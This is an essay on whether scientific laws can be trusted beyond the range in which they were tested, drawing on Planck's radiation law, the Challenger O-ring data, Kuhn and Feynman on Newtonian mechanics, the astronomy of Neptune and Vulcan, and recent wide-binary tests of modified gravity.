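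In 1900, Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum extended the measurements to 51.2 micrometres and nearly 1,500°C. They reflected the radiation off rock-salt surfaces six times. Rock salt reflects that wavelength strongly and most others weakly, so little radiation at other wavelengths remained. They reached values of λT three times as large as anyone had reached by splitting the radiation into a spectrum. At their highest temperature, stray radiation still made up almost 8% of the signal. They measured it separately with a plate that blocked the 51.2-micrometre rays and let most of the rest through.

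From 0°C upwards, the measured signal rose in direct proportion to the temperature difference between the black body and the detector. That is a rise of about 48% between 1,000°C and 1,474°C. Planck's formula gives 49% and Wien's about 12%, so a contamination of 8% could not have explained the gap between Wien's law and the measurements, even if the experimenters had not corrected for it.

Planck had derived Wien's law from electromagnetic theory and had told the German Physical Society that it must be true. Rubens visited him on 7 October 1900, and Planck found his new formula that evening (Orozco, 2020). He presented it to the Society twelve days later. In *On an Improvement of Wien's Equation for the Spectrum*, Planck (1900) conceded that Wien's law "at most has the character of a limiting case" and owed its simple form to the restriction to short wavelengths and low temperatures. Lord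 Rayleigh had objected earlier that year, without any new data, that under Wien's formula the intensity at each wavelength levels off however hot the body becomes, which he thought improbable.

Planck's preference for simplicity misled him about Wien's law but later helped him replace it. He looked for the simplest expression that would reduce to Wien's law where that law worked. In his theory, Wien's law follows if a quantity describing how the entropy of a tiny vibrating source depends on its energy U is proportional to 1/U. Planck tried 1/[U(β + U)], where β is a constant. When U is much smaller than β, this expression is nearly proportional to 1/U, which gives Wien's law. A physicist who had measured only at short wavelengths and low temperatures would have had no reason to add β.

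The new measurements did not single out Planck's formula either. An empirical formula by Lummer and Eugen Jahnke, with an exponent of 1.3 chosen to fit the data, matched the long-wave readings almost as well. The two formulas diverge at short wavelengths. If they are set to agree at the peak of the spectrum for a body at 1,600 kelvins, the Lummer–Jahnke formula gives only about 40% of Planck's intensity in orange light. Planck preferred his own mainly for its simple structure, which he thought more likely to lead to a general explanation. Within two months he had derived it from the assumption that energy comes in units of a definite size. His preference proved right, but he had been just as confident about Wien's law.

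### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each flight had six of these joints, which rubber O-rings were supposed to seal, and the engineers had reason to think that cold rubber would seal less well. The forecast temperature was 31°F (about −1°C), while the coldest of the 23 earlier flights with data had been at 53°F.

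Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, first advised in writing against launching below 53°F. Following that advice would have kept the shuttle inside its tested range. The company's managers then reversed the advice while its engineers continued to object. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who made the final decision did not know about the advice or the objections.

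Part of the debate rested on a misreading of the data inside the range. *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (Simonoff, 1999) reproduces a table that two Thiokol employees later used to illustrate the reasoning. It lists the seven flights with damaged O-rings and shows no trend, since two rings were damaged at 53°F and two at 75°F. But it omits the 16 flights without damage, all at 66°F or above. With those included, all four flights below 66°F had damage, compared with three of the other 19.

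Extending the trend to the forecast temperature of 31°F is harder. Simonoff fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and keeps a probability between 0 and 1, to all 23 flights. His coefficients imply a 0.82 probability of damage for each O-ring at 31°F. When he left out the 75°F flight, in which gas had blown past two rings without eroding them, the figure rose to 0.96. Both curves fitted the flights well by the usual tests. Leaving out one flight at the warm end of the range, 44 degrees above the forecast, cut the estimated chance of a ring surviving undamaged from about one in five to one in 25.

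The best-known reanalysis, by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), used only the data available on the night before the launch. They also chose a logistic curve. Draper reports that their estimate of the probability that a given O-ring would erode at 31°F had a mean of 0.88 and a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1. A shuttle can survive the erosion of one ring, and they estimated a lower probability of catastrophic joint failure, at least 13% at 31°F compared with about 2% at 60°F.

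Draper thought that their interval was too narrow because they had assumed a logistic curve. He repeated the analysis with six models, giving each the same prior probability. One was the logistic curve, and two used other S-shaped curves, the probit and the complementary log-log. Two more added a second variable to the logistic curve, and in the last, temperature had no effect.

| Model | Probability after 23 flights | Mean estimate of erosion probability at 31°F |
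|---|---|---|
| Probit | 0.300 | 0.85 |
| Logistic | 0.286 | 0.90 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.282 | 0.97 |
| Logistic, with leak-test pressure | 0.064 | 0.88 |
| Logistic, with temperature squared | 0.063 | 0.54 |
| No temperature effect | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The flight data nearly ruled out the claim that temperature makes no difference, which could be tested within the range flown. The data supported the first three models almost equally, as the likelihood-ratio argument predicts for curves that Draper describes as "virtually coincidental" over those temperatures. The model with temperature squared also fitted well but lost support because it has an extra adjustable number, as the spring law did with its unknown k. Of the five models that include temperature, it also gives by far the lowest estimate of the risk at 31°F. Favoring simpler models therefore raised the combined estimate, though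 no flight had tested whether their curves continue down to that temperature.

Combining all six models gave the same mean as before, 0.88, but a 90% interval from 0.33 to 1. Draper estimated that this interval reflects about as much information as observing one O-ring at 31°F, whereas the original interval implied the equivalent of observing three.

Michael Lavine, in a 1991 analysis that Draper also reports, did not fit a curve. He assumed only that the O-rings failed independently and that cold never makes failure less likely. Two of the six rings had eroded at 53°F, so his best estimate of the probability of failure at 31°F was anything from one third upwards. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, also rejected fitted curves for so large an extrapolation. They proposed that engineers state their own judgement of how strongly temperature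 affects the rings, with a separate probability of damage for each answer.

We can't tell from the accident which of these estimates was best, because it was one flight and nobody knows whether the five joints that did not burn through were damaged. The temperature is also uncertain. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident gives 36°F for the air at launch and about 28°F, calculated from a thermal model, for the coldest part of the joint that failed.

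The launch decision did not depend on a precise figure. Even a one-in-three chance of erosion per ring would have meant an expected two damaged rings on the flight, as many as on any earlier one, and Draper found that allowing for more uncertainty strengthened the case against launching. After the accident, investigators tested O-rings in the cold on a small laboratory rig that did not fully reproduce a real joint. With the gap set to 0.004 inches, probably about the same as in the joint that failed, the rings did not seal at 25°F, and they sealed consistently without leaking only once the temperature reached 55°F.

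## Should a law be claimed only for the range in which it was tested?

When Morton Thiokol first advised against launching the Challenger below 53°F, the company took the coldest earlier flight as the limit of what it could claim for the O-rings. Some philosophers and scientists would likewise claim a law of nature only for the conditions in which people have tested it, and only to the precision of those tests. Unless the tests were faulty, such a claim can't turn out to be wrong. The mathematician Arnold Neumaier takes nearly this position in *Can good theories be falsified?*, arguing that new data can at worst narrow the region in which a good theory is valid or accurate.

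The American historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who opposed this restrictive view, stated it carefully in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He associated it with early logical positivism, a philosophical movement that tied scientific claims closely to observation, and presented it as a defence of Newtonian mechanics that runs roughly as follows.

1. Most engineers still use Newtonian mechanics with great success, and so do physicists for some problems.
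2. Physicists can prove from Einstein's theory that this is safe. Newton's equations will be as good as the measuring instruments, provided that speeds are far below that of light and a few other conditions hold.
3. Newtonian mechanics is therefore a special case of Einstein's theory, and no theory can conflict with its own special case.
4. Some Newtonians did claim that their laws were exact, or that they held at very high speeds. They had no evidence for this, so they were not being scientific when they claimed it.
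5. Einstein refuted only those extravagant claims. Whatever the evidence supported before 1905, it still supports.

Kuhn disagreed. He thought that anyone who accepts Einstein's theory has to admit that Newton's was wrong, just as anyone who accepts Copernicus has to give up Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy. He acknowledged that this was a minority opinion.

The defence includes the doubtful historical claim that a few incautious Newtonians were to blame. According to *Continuity and discontinuity in theory change* (Dieks, 2024), doubting that Newtonian mechanics was true in principle once seemed absurd, and many people hoped to secure other sciences by deducing them from it. Newton himself was more careful and presented his theory as open to revision. But a physicist in 1850 who wanted to restrict the laws of motion to speeds below some limit would not have known which limit to choose.

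Limiting the old law to low speeds would not have been enough to make it consistent with relativity. Dieks points out that a new theory reproduces its predecessor's successful predictions only approximately, so strictly speaking it contradicts them even where the old theory worked. A defender of the old law therefore has to restrict its precision as well as its range, as Feynman did when he restated the old law about mass. Relativity does not contradict the restricted claim, but that claim is much weaker than Newton's.

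### Phlogiston and Aristotle

Kuhn objected that the same defence would save any theory that had ever worked for anything. His example is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought was present in everything that burns. They used it to explain why metals had more in common with one another than their ores did, since every metal was supposedly an earth combined with phlogiston. They could also use it to explain why burning carbon or sulphur produces acids, and why the air in a closed vessel shrinks when something burns in it. If they had claimed the theory only for these phenomena, Kuhn argued, nobody could ever have challenged it. One problem for the theory was that metals gain weight when they burn, even though they were supposed to lose phlogiston. A chemist who followed the restrictive view could have avoided this problem by excluding weight from the theory's scope.

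One might answer that Newtonian mechanics is a different case, because physicists can calculate from its successor where it works and how well. But this is also true of Aristotle's theory of motion, which hardly anyone wants to defend. In the version that Dieks gives, a force F moves a body at speed

v = F/R,

where R is the resistance of the surrounding medium. In Newtonian mechanics a force produces acceleration instead. If the medium resists in proportion to speed, a body of mass m that starts from rest reaches, after time t, the speed

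v = (F/R)(1 − e^(−Rt/m)).

The second term in the bracket corrects Aristotle's law, and it shrinks over time. A steel ball two millimetres across, sinking through honey, comes within 1% of the speed Aristotle's law predicts in a few thousandths of a second. A cannonball dropped through air keeps gaining speed for many seconds, so Aristotle's law is no use for it. Aristotle's law therefore also has a domain of validity to a stated precision, and we can calculate its limits from Newtonian mechanics.

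Kuhn's objection succeeds against anyone who credits a theory for never having failed within its range, because every theory that ever worked passes that test if the range is narrow enough. Newton's laws differ from Aristotle's in covering a wider range and holding more precisely within it. But the objection is no reason to stop using an old law inside its range. Someone designing a machine to bottle honey could safely use Aristotle's formula, and Kuhn observed that surveyors still learn earth-centred astronomy.

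### Research outside the tested range

Kuhn also objected that the restrictive view would end research. The restriction has to limit a theory to the kinds of phenomena and the degree of precision covered by existing evidence, so scientists could not rely on the theory in any experiment that went further in either respect. Kuhn found no logical fault in this. But scientists notice an anomaly only when they expected something else, and they expect something only if they apply the theory where it has no full precedent. If a theory is binding only for its existing applications, he wrote, "there can be no surprises, anomalies, or crises", and scientists need these to see where a theory should be replaced.

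Newtonian theory, for example, left 43 arcseconds per century of the precession of Mercury's orbit unexplained. An astronomer who claimed laws only for the range in which they had been tested could have concluded that Newton's law of gravity was accurate only to about that precision. The discrepancy was a problem only for people who expected the law to be more accurate.

Feynman defended extrapolation. He argued that someone who never says a law is true where they have not already looked does "not know anything", because they can't make predictions, which he considered the whole use of science. Extrapolation makes science uncertain, but he thought this acceptable and said that anyone who had believed science to be certain was mistaken.

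His main example is the conservation of energy, the law that the total amount of energy never changes. When a neutron broke up, physicists could at first detect only a proton and an electron, whose energies did not add up to the neutron's. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed for a while that the law held only on average. The alternative was to trust the law and infer that something unseen was carrying off the missing energy. That inference was right, and physicists later detected the particle, the antineutrino, directly.

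Astronomers had reasoned the same way when they looked for an unseen planet near Mercury, but there was no such planet. At the time, nobody could have told from the form of the argument which conclusion would prove correct. In both cases, though, trusting the law gave people something definite to look for, which merely noting that its range had ended would not have done.

Feynman switches between saying that a law is true in a new region and making a guess about it, but these are different. *Proposing* a law for untested conditions means working out what it predicts there so that somebody can check. *Believing* it means thinking that the prediction is probably correct. *Relying* on it means acting in a way that will do harm if the prediction is wrong.

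Most of what Kuhn and Feynman say about research supports only proposing that a law holds outside its tested range, rather than believing that it does. An experiment can reveal an anomaly even if the experimenter doubted the law from the start. Bucherer, for instance, doubted the relativistic formula when he began to test it. A cautious scientist could believe a law only within its tested range and still calculate what it implies at ten times the tested speed, then build the apparatus to test that prediction.

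Kuhn would probably have replied that scientists don't limit their belief in a law to the range in which it was tested. He wrote about commitment to a theory, and few astronomers would have spent years on a discrepancy of a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit if they had thought Newton's law was only a guess at that precision. This point about motivation may well be true.

Proposing a law is also not quite enough in practice, because an experimenter who tests one law outside its range usually has to rely on others outside theirs. Kaufmann, for instance, used the standard formulas for electric and magnetic deflection at speeds where nobody had checked them. If experimenters could use only what had a precedent, very few new experiments would be possible. The risk in this kind of reliance is mild, since the harm is usually a wrong result that somebody else can correct, as Abraham corrected Kaufmann.

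### Does Newton's theory follow from Einstein's?

The restrictive view also depends on the claim that Newtonian mechanics is a special case of Einstein's, and Kuhn denied it. He described how the derivation would go. One begins with the statements that make up relativity theory, which refer to position, time, mass and so on. To these one adds a condition such as

(v/c)² ≪ 1,

which means that the square of the speed, compared with that of light, is very small. From the enlarged set one deduces new statements that look exactly like Newton's laws.

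Kuhn called this derivation of Newton's laws from Einstein's spurious. In the derived laws, m still stands for Einstein's mass, which can turn into energy, whereas Newton's mass is conserved. At low speeds people can measure both in the same way, but Kuhn insisted that they are still different things. The derived laws become Newton's only if one changes the meanings of their terms, and laws reached that way have not been derived in any ordinary sense of the word.

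Rivadulla replied that mass means the same in both theories. He began from the relativistic energy and momentum, E = γmc² and p = γmv. Both depend on how fast the observer is moving relative to the body. But if one combines them as

(E/c)² − p² = γ²m²(c² − v²) = m²c²,

the γ cancels, and every observer who moves steadily gets the same m. In relativity, as in Newtonian mechanics, mass is then a property of the body itself. This answers the Austrian philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who had argued that relativistic mass describes a body's relation to a frame of reference while Newtonian mass belongs to the body alone.

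It is a less complete answer to Kuhn, who had written that mass in Einstein's theory can turn into energy. A quantity can be the same for every observer and still change when something happens. Suppose two one-kilogram lumps of clay, each moving at 30 metres per second, collide head-on and stick together. Their 900 joules of kinetic energy become mostly heat, and until the clay cools its mass is greater than two kilograms by about a hundred-thousandth of a millionth of a gram. The change is proportionally much larger when a uranium nucleus, hardly moving beforehand, splits in a reactor. The pieces have about 0.1% less mass in total than the nucleus had. Newton's theory does not allow the mass to change in either case.

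Rivadulla agrees with two Italian philosophers of physics, Maria Luisa Dalla Chiara and Giuliano Toraldo di Francia, that Einstein was talking about the same quantities as Newton but discovered properties in them that Newton had not expected. People learned that whales are mammals without changing which animals they called whales. If the word "mass" works the same way, Newton had a false belief about mass, and the derivation yields his equations but not everything he believed about them. This reading seems the most reasonable, but it doesn't save the restrictive view, because it still implies that Newton was wrong about something.

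The philosopher Simon Saunders defends continuity on other grounds in *To What Physics Corresponds* (1993). He grants that a critic can always find some theorem or explanation in an old theory with no exact counterpart in the new one, but he argues that the mathematical structure of theories of motion lasts. Ancient astronomers described a planet as moving on a small circle whose centre moved around a larger one. Nobody now believes in those circles, but adding them up was a primitive form of Fourier analysis, which scientists still use to break a repeating motion into simple rotations. Similarly, Einstein took from Newtonian mechanics the idea that the laws are the same for all observers in steady motion, and developed it without regard to its form in Newton's theory.

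Dieks is not persuaded that such survivals show the old theory was partly true, because a new theory has to reproduce the old one's successes and so is bound to resemble it in some ways. For someone who wants to extrapolate, the more pressing difficulty is knowing in advance which parts will last. In a draft chapter called *Small-r realism* (2026), the philosopher of science John Norton argues that there seems to be no way to identify the indispensable parts of a theory when it is first proposed, and that doing so can be hard even with hindsight. A physicist in 1890 might have bet on the conservation of mass as readily as on the conservation of energy.

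Kuhn accepted that the derivation, spurious or not, explains why Newton's laws had seemed to work and justifies a driver in acting as if the world were Newtonian. A driver needs only accurate predictions, and Newton's laws give those at driving speeds regardless of what "mass" means.

### Theories with known limits

The physicist Fritz Rohrlich and the philosopher Larry Hardin wanted to keep what is sensible in the restrictive view without banning the use of laws outside their tested range. In *Established Theories*, Rohrlich and Hardin (1983) defined an established theory as a mature one whose limits of validity are known. They argued that these limits protect it from being falsified by a later theory that supersedes it. According to *From the two notions of paradigm and reduction between theories* (2020), Rohrlich graded theories in three steps. Physicists accept a theory when it substantially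 agrees with the data. It becomes mature when experimental and theoretical practice have borne it out, and established when physicists also know its limits. He counted the domain of validity as part of the theory, along with its mathematics, language, concepts and account of what exists.

Norton complains that calling a theory approximately true "tells us nothing about where the theory fails", and for most theories he is right. But the claim has a definite meaning for Newtonian mechanics, because physicists can calculate the theory's error at any speed.

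But physicists can do this only because they have relativity. Before 1905 nobody could have calculated the error from Newton's theory. The evidence against the theory did not reveal its limits either, because astronomers blamed Mercury's extra motion on the unseen planet and Kaufmann blamed his results on electromagnetic fields. In 1904 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested in a lecture that physicists might need a new mechanics in which nothing could go faster than light. But he was guessing at a theory that did not yet exist, and could not give engineers or astronomers an agreed limit to work with.

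By Rohrlich and Hardin's definition, Newtonian mechanics was mature in 1900 but not established. It became established, and protected from being falsified by its successor, only when that successor arrived. A physicist in 1900 could not have used the definition to tell that Newton's laws would be unreliable for an electron moving at nine-tenths of the speed of light.

Physicists discovered the limits of Newton's laws in stages. In 1910 a physicist could have stated the limit on speed, but general relativity did not show the limit set by strong gravity until 1915, and quantum mechanics did not show the limit for things as small as atoms until the 1920s. At each earlier stage the list of known limits was missing an important one, and nobody can prove that the present list is complete.

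Rohrlich and Hardin could fairly reply that they never meant to advise people in 1900. They were defending scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories describe the world as it really is, against the American philosopher Larry Laudan, who had argued that many successful theories of the past turned out to be false. For that purpose, knowing the limits now may be enough. Their account also gives good reason to rely on an old law inside limits calculated from a newer one, as engineers do with Newton's laws. It offers much less help with the newest theories, which have no successor. Physicists expect general relativity to fail where quantum effects matter, but they have no accepted theory from which to calculate exactly where, or by how much.

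Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, called a theory *closed* when its concepts and laws fit together so tightly that small changes cannot improve it. He held that such a theory is permanently correct, but only for phenomena that its concepts fit, and that the established theories of physics have this restricted validity. The philosopher Gregor Schiemann, in *Werner Heisenberg’s Position on a Hypothetical Conception of Science* (2009), presents this as part of a wider change from seeing scientific knowledge as certain to seeing it as hypothetical.

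Heisenberg read Kuhn's book soon after it appeared and discussed it with him in 1963. Alisa Bokulich's study of that conversation, *Heisenberg Meets Kuhn*, finds that they agreed on a surprising amount. Both thought that the parts of a theory must be accepted or rejected together, that theories change by revolution, and that the concepts of successive theories do not fully match. Bokulich concludes that they disagreed about realism.

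Heisenberg's limit depends on whether the concepts fit, while Rohrlich and Hardin's depends on a number such as a speed, but Heisenberg's does no better on the question of 1905. Kaufmann could easily apply the words "mass", "speed" and "force" to an electron at 0.9c, and he could measure what they referred to. Failed predictions showed that Newton's concepts did not fit. Someone who has to wait for a failed prediction to learn that a theory does not apply cannot use the theory to decide in advance where to stop.

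### Believing and relying

Even when a law's limits are unknown, there can be good reasons to believe it somewhat beyond the range in which it was tested. Norton quotes a conversation in which Feynman said that flying saucers were very unlikely, and a layman objected that he could not call them unlikely unless he could prove them impossible. Feynman answered that scientists say only what is more likely and what is less likely. Treating every claim outside the tested range as equally unscientific, as the restrictive view does, is a version of the layman's mistake. In 1900 a physicist had far more reason to trust Newton's laws for a comet moving slightly faster than any previously observed than for an electron near the speed of light.

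Norton gives the example of a 20-year-old who can expect to live another 55.63 years, or 20,319 days. Each morning this person infers that today will not be their last. On average the inference is right 20,318 times and wrong once, and nobody thinks it unreasonable because of that one failure. The example is a good defence of holding beliefs that might be false. But the inference relies on a table of how long other people have lived, and extrapolators often lack comparable data. If the person had only their own record, their evidence for surviving another day would grow each day and be greatest on the day they died.

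Believing a law to be very probably true may still not be enough to justify relying on it. Suppose that relying on the law gains B if the law holds and loses L if it fails, and that p is the probability that it fails. On average, relying on it pays only if

p < B/(B + L).

The spring from the first section was tested up to 5 newtons, and its owner wants to hang an 8-newton lamp from it over a glass cabinet. A stronger bracket would cost £5, and the lamp will do £1,000 of damage if the spring stretches too far, so relying on the spring is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about one in 200. If she is 99% sure that the straight-line law still holds at 8 newtons, she should believe it but still buy the bracket, because a 1% chance of failure is too high. The spring deforms only at 12 newtons, so it would have held, but that does not make the bracket a mistake. She could also propose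 the law for 8 newtons and test it by first hanging that weight over a cushion, where a failure would do almost no damage.

The restrictive view makes most sense as a rule about when to rely on a law, for cases where failure would be disastrous and nobody can say how likely it is. The Challenger's engineers could object to the launch without believing that the O-rings would fail at 31°F, as long as they thought failure too likely for a flight with seven people on board. Kuhn's and Feynman's arguments about the needs of research were no reason to override the engineers, since cold rubber could be tested in a laboratory.

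Even for the shuttle, a safety rule can't consist only of staying within the tested range. Two O-rings had been damaged at 53°F, the lower end of that range, so staying within it would not by itself have made a launch safe. Every launch also has a combination of wind, humidity and ageing parts that no earlier flight has had, so a rule that forbade all untested conditions would have kept the shuttle on the ground. Engineers who name 53°F as the limit have already judged that temperature matters and that many other differences between flights do not.

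## What besides more tests can justify going beyond the range?

The Challenger's engineers had reason to fear a launch at 31°F, although no shuttle had launched below 53°F, because they knew something about how rubber behaves in the cold. The flight record only added to that knowledge. People often rely on this kind of background knowledge when they apply a law to untested conditions, and philosophers and physicists have tried to work out when it justifies doing so.

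### Closing the loop

By 1900 astronomers had repeatedly made discoveries by using Newton's law of gravity. Smith argues that this was much stronger evidence for the law than a list of correct predictions would have been. If agreement between calculated and observed planetary positions counts in the law's favour, as on the usual view, it counts equally for any other formula that gives the same positions. Newton himself knew of seven ways to calculate planetary orbits, all about equally accurate. Calculation and observation also seldom agreed completely. Smith finds only one period in three centuries without a recognised discrepancy, about thirty years from 1788.

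Smith describes a different procedure, which he calls closing the loop. Astronomers provisionally take the law to be exact, calculate how the planets would move if only the known forces acted on them, and compare the result with observation. If the law is right, any regular pattern in the difference must come from something physical that they left out, so they propose a cause. They then look for an effect of that cause other than the one that led them to propose it. If they find one, they add the cause to the calculation and start again, which usually reveals a smaller discrepancy that the larger one had masked.

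Neptune is the best-known case. By the mid-1840s Uranus was about 120 arcseconds from its calculated position. Astronomers could see this discrepancy clearly only because they had already allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. One suggestion was that the inverse-square law stopped being exact beyond Saturn, which would have meant that extending it to Uranus had failed. Le Verrier and the English astronomer John Couch Adams instead calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and observers in Berlin found it in 1846. Both men had its orbit and mass badly wrong. They got the direction right mainly because Uranus had passed Neptune in 1821, in the middle of the observations. But there was also evidence for Neptune that didn't come from the motion of Uranus. It was visible as a disc, astronomers could calculate its mass from its moon, and it disturbed Saturn slightly.

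More often astronomers found that something familiar had an effect they had overlooked. Jupiter and Saturn drift ahead of and behind their expected positions over a cycle of nearly 900 years, with Saturn off by as much as twice the width of the full moon. Newton had expected the two planets' effects on each other to cancel out each time Jupiter passed Saturn. In 1785 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that they don't. The orbits are not circles around a common centre, and for about 450 years at a time two out of every three passes happen on the same side of the line where the orbits come closest. This leaves a small push, which accumulates. Later, the Moon's irregular motion led astronomers to suspect that the Earth's rotation, which they used as their clock, was uneven. If so, everything else they timed by it should have seemed irregular too, and they found matching discrepancies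 for Mercury, Venus and the Earth's orbit.

If Newton's law had merely fitted the old observations, there would have been no reason to expect its discrepancies with later ones to keep leading astronomers to real planets and real irregularities in the Earth's rotation. This is a good argument against curve-fits such as the contrived spring laws of the first section, but not against general relativity, which also implies Neptune and the 900-year cycle. Two centuries of explaining such discrepancies therefore barely changed the odds between Newton's theory and general relativity until astronomers found the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Smith claims only that the record showed the law to hold of the physical world to about the accuracy of the discrepancies it had explained.

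He also points out that the discoveries still held after the theory changed. Astronomers who adopted general relativity could still accept the existence of Neptune and Laplace's account of Jupiter and Saturn. In 1900, it would have been safer to rely on what Newton's law had helped people find than on the law itself at untested speeds.

### Vulcan

An obvious weakness of this procedure is that if astronomers may always blame a discrepancy on something unseen, no discrepancy ever has to count against the law. Smith answers that the unseen cause must have other effects that astronomers can check. The hunt for a planet inside Mercury's orbit shows that this requirement works, but that it can take a long time.

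In 1859 a French doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported a small dark spot crossing the sun. Le Verrier accepted it as the planet he had predicted, and it became known as Vulcan. A planet so close to the sun should have crossed it again and been visible beside it during a total eclipse. Two American observers thought they saw it at the eclipse of 1878, but the positions they reported did not agree, and photographs taken at eclipses in the early twentieth century showed nothing large enough to disturb Mercury's orbit.

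Others suspected the law. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that gravity falls off slightly faster than the square of the distance. Newton had shown that if the force varies as the nth power of distance, a body in a nearly circular orbit turns through

360°/√(3 + n)

between one closest approach and the next. With n = −2 this is exactly one full turn. Mercury's unexplained shift is about 0.104 arcseconds an orbit, which requires n = −2.00000016.

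Hall chose his exponent to fit Mercury's motion, but it could be checked on the Moon. The Moon goes round the Earth about 1,330 times a century, so the same exponent would move its closest point about an extra 140 arcseconds a century. The American astronomer George William Hill, whom Smith quotes, thought in 1877 that observers could measure the motion of this point to about one part in 500,000, or 30 arcseconds a century. The observations were therefore precise enough to test Hall's exponent, but the calculations weren't until Ernest Brown improved them around 1903. The improved calculations ruled out Hall's change.

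By then astronomers had been looking for the cause of Mercury's extra motion for over forty years without success. Most of them kept using Newton's law during that time, and they were right to do so for almost every purpose.

### Unseen matter or different gravity

Astronomers now face a similar choice on a larger scale. According to Newton's law, stars that orbit outside most of a galaxy's visible matter should move more slowly the further out they are. In many galaxies their speed stays nearly constant instead. Most physicists conclude that galaxies contain large amounts of unseen *dark matter*. Its effects also appear in the bending of light by galaxy clusters and in the radiation left over from the early universe. Vulcan lacked this kind of separate evidence. However, no laboratory has detected a particle of dark matter in a way that others could confirm.

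In 1983 the Israeli physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), in which gravity departs from Newton's law below an acceleration a₀ of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. This is some 50 million times weaker than the sun's pull on the Earth. Well below a₀, the true acceleration a is related to the Newtonian one by

a²/a₀ = GM/r².

For a circular orbit, a = v²/r, so the distance r cancels and v⁴ = GMa₀. The speed no longer depends on distance, as observed.

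Kyu-Hyun Chae's group in Seoul, which argues for a MOND-like anomaly, writes in *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration* (2026) that general relativity's success where gravity is strong does not guarantee that it is correct where gravity is extremely weak. The group tests this on wide binaries, pairs of stars thousands of times further apart than the Earth is from the sun. Such an orbit contains too little dark matter to affect it, so if the stars moved faster than predicted, that would point to a problem with the law of gravity.

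The effect is small. For two stars with a combined mass of 1.4 suns, the acceleration falls to a₀ at a separation of about 8,300 times the Earth–sun distance, where a circular orbit has a relative speed of 390 metres per second. MOND predicts that gravity there is about 1.35 to 1.4 times as strong as Newton's law implies. Orbital speed is proportional to the square root of the force, so the stronger gravity increases the speed by less than 20%, or around 70 metres per second. The European satellite Gaia measures motion across the sky precisely enough to detect this difference, but its measurements along the line of sight are typically uncertain by about 1,000 metres per second, as *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries* (2025) notes.

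Published tests of gravity in wide binary stars contradict each other. *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* (2026) contrasts results drawn from the same catalogue of stars. Chae reported a departure from Newtonian gravity at up to about five standard deviations, while Indranil Banik's group found in 2024 that the data favoured Newtonian gravity by 19 standard deviations. Chance could not plausibly produce either result, so at least one group must have made a systematic mistake.

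One possible explanation is how the groups select their data. In *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests*, Chae and Yoon (2026) criticise Banik's rule for discarding imprecise measurements. The rule drops most pairs whose ratio of measured speed to Newtonian circular speed is uncertain by more than 0.1. Wide pairs move slowly, so the same error in speed makes their ratio more uncertain, and an error in the stars' mass matters more when the ratio is high. Among the widest pairs, the rule is therefore more likely to discard the fast ones. When Chae and Yoon simulated binaries that obey Newton's law, the rule made the widest ones look too slow with speed errors of 35 metres per second, but made no difference with errors of 20 metres per second. They conclude that gravity is boosted by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6.

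Hidden third stars could cause the opposite mistake. If one member of a pair is actually two stars close together, their motion around each other adds to the measured speed and can look like stronger gravity. In some samples, up to half the apparent pairs may contain a hidden third star. Chae and Yoon estimate the fraction from closer pairs, where everyone expects Newton's law to hold, and use it to interpret the wider ones. This is reasonable, but it makes the test of gravity depend on another extrapolation. *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (2026) applied stricter selection and found no evidence for MOND, though Chae and Yoon object that it had only 61 pairs at low enough accelerations.

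More precise line-of-sight speeds have not yet settled the dispute. *Probing the nature of gravity in the low-acceleration limit* (2025) describes two samples from that year, 312 pairs with Gaia velocities and 32 with velocities accurate to within tens of metres per second. Newtonian orbits fitted 31 of the 32. Chae reanalysed the same 32 and preferred MOND, partly because the Newtonian fits put too many of the widely separated pairs near their closest approach, where stars move fastest. One would expect too many fast stars if gravity were stronger than the fits assume. His group then reported a boost in gravity of 1.6 ± 0.2 from 36 new pairs, while *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits* (2026) found none.

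In *Orbital Parameters for 65 Wide Binary Systems* (October 2026), Pasquini, Saglia and colleagues fitted Newtonian orbits to 65 of 70 pairs of stars. Four of the other pairs had probably already separated, and the fifth belongs to a young group of stars and is probably drifting apart. A successful fit is weak evidence, because nobody knows precisely how much further away one star is than the other, which leaves the fit a lot of freedom. So Pasquini and colleagues also checked whether the orbits had the expected mix of shapes and phases. The mix was distorted, but more at high accelerations than at low ones, the reverse of what MOND would produce. Any boost changed the speed by a factor of 0.95 to 1.05 (one standard deviation either way), or the strength of gravity by a factor of roughly 0.9 to 1.1. Only 28 of the pairs had accelerations below 10⁻⁹ m/s², a threshold that is still eight times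 a₀.

Evidence from much greater distances favours the standard theory. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists reveal the hidden forces shaping how gravity works across the Universe* reports that Patricio Gallardo and colleagues studied how galaxy clusters move towards one another across tens of millions of light-years. They found that gravity falls off as distance to the power 2.1 ± 0.3. Newton's law gives an exponent of 2, and MOND gives 1 at that scale.

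The loop can at least settle a dispute like the one over wide binaries, because a good enough telescope could detect a hidden third star through effects of its own. Gaia's next catalogue, based on 66 months of observations, is due on 2 December 2026, according to *Gaia DR4* (2026), a notice from CNRS, the French national research centre. *Estimator forensics* fixed its method of analysis in advance, so that nobody can adjust it to get a preferred answer.

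### Knowing why a regularity holds

Norton, in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), compares two inferences. The first is that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do, and the second is that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. They have the same form, but only the first is good. Bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally melt at the same temperature, whereas "wax" names many different mixtures. Norton concludes that facts about the subject, rather than any general rule of induction, justify an inductive inference.

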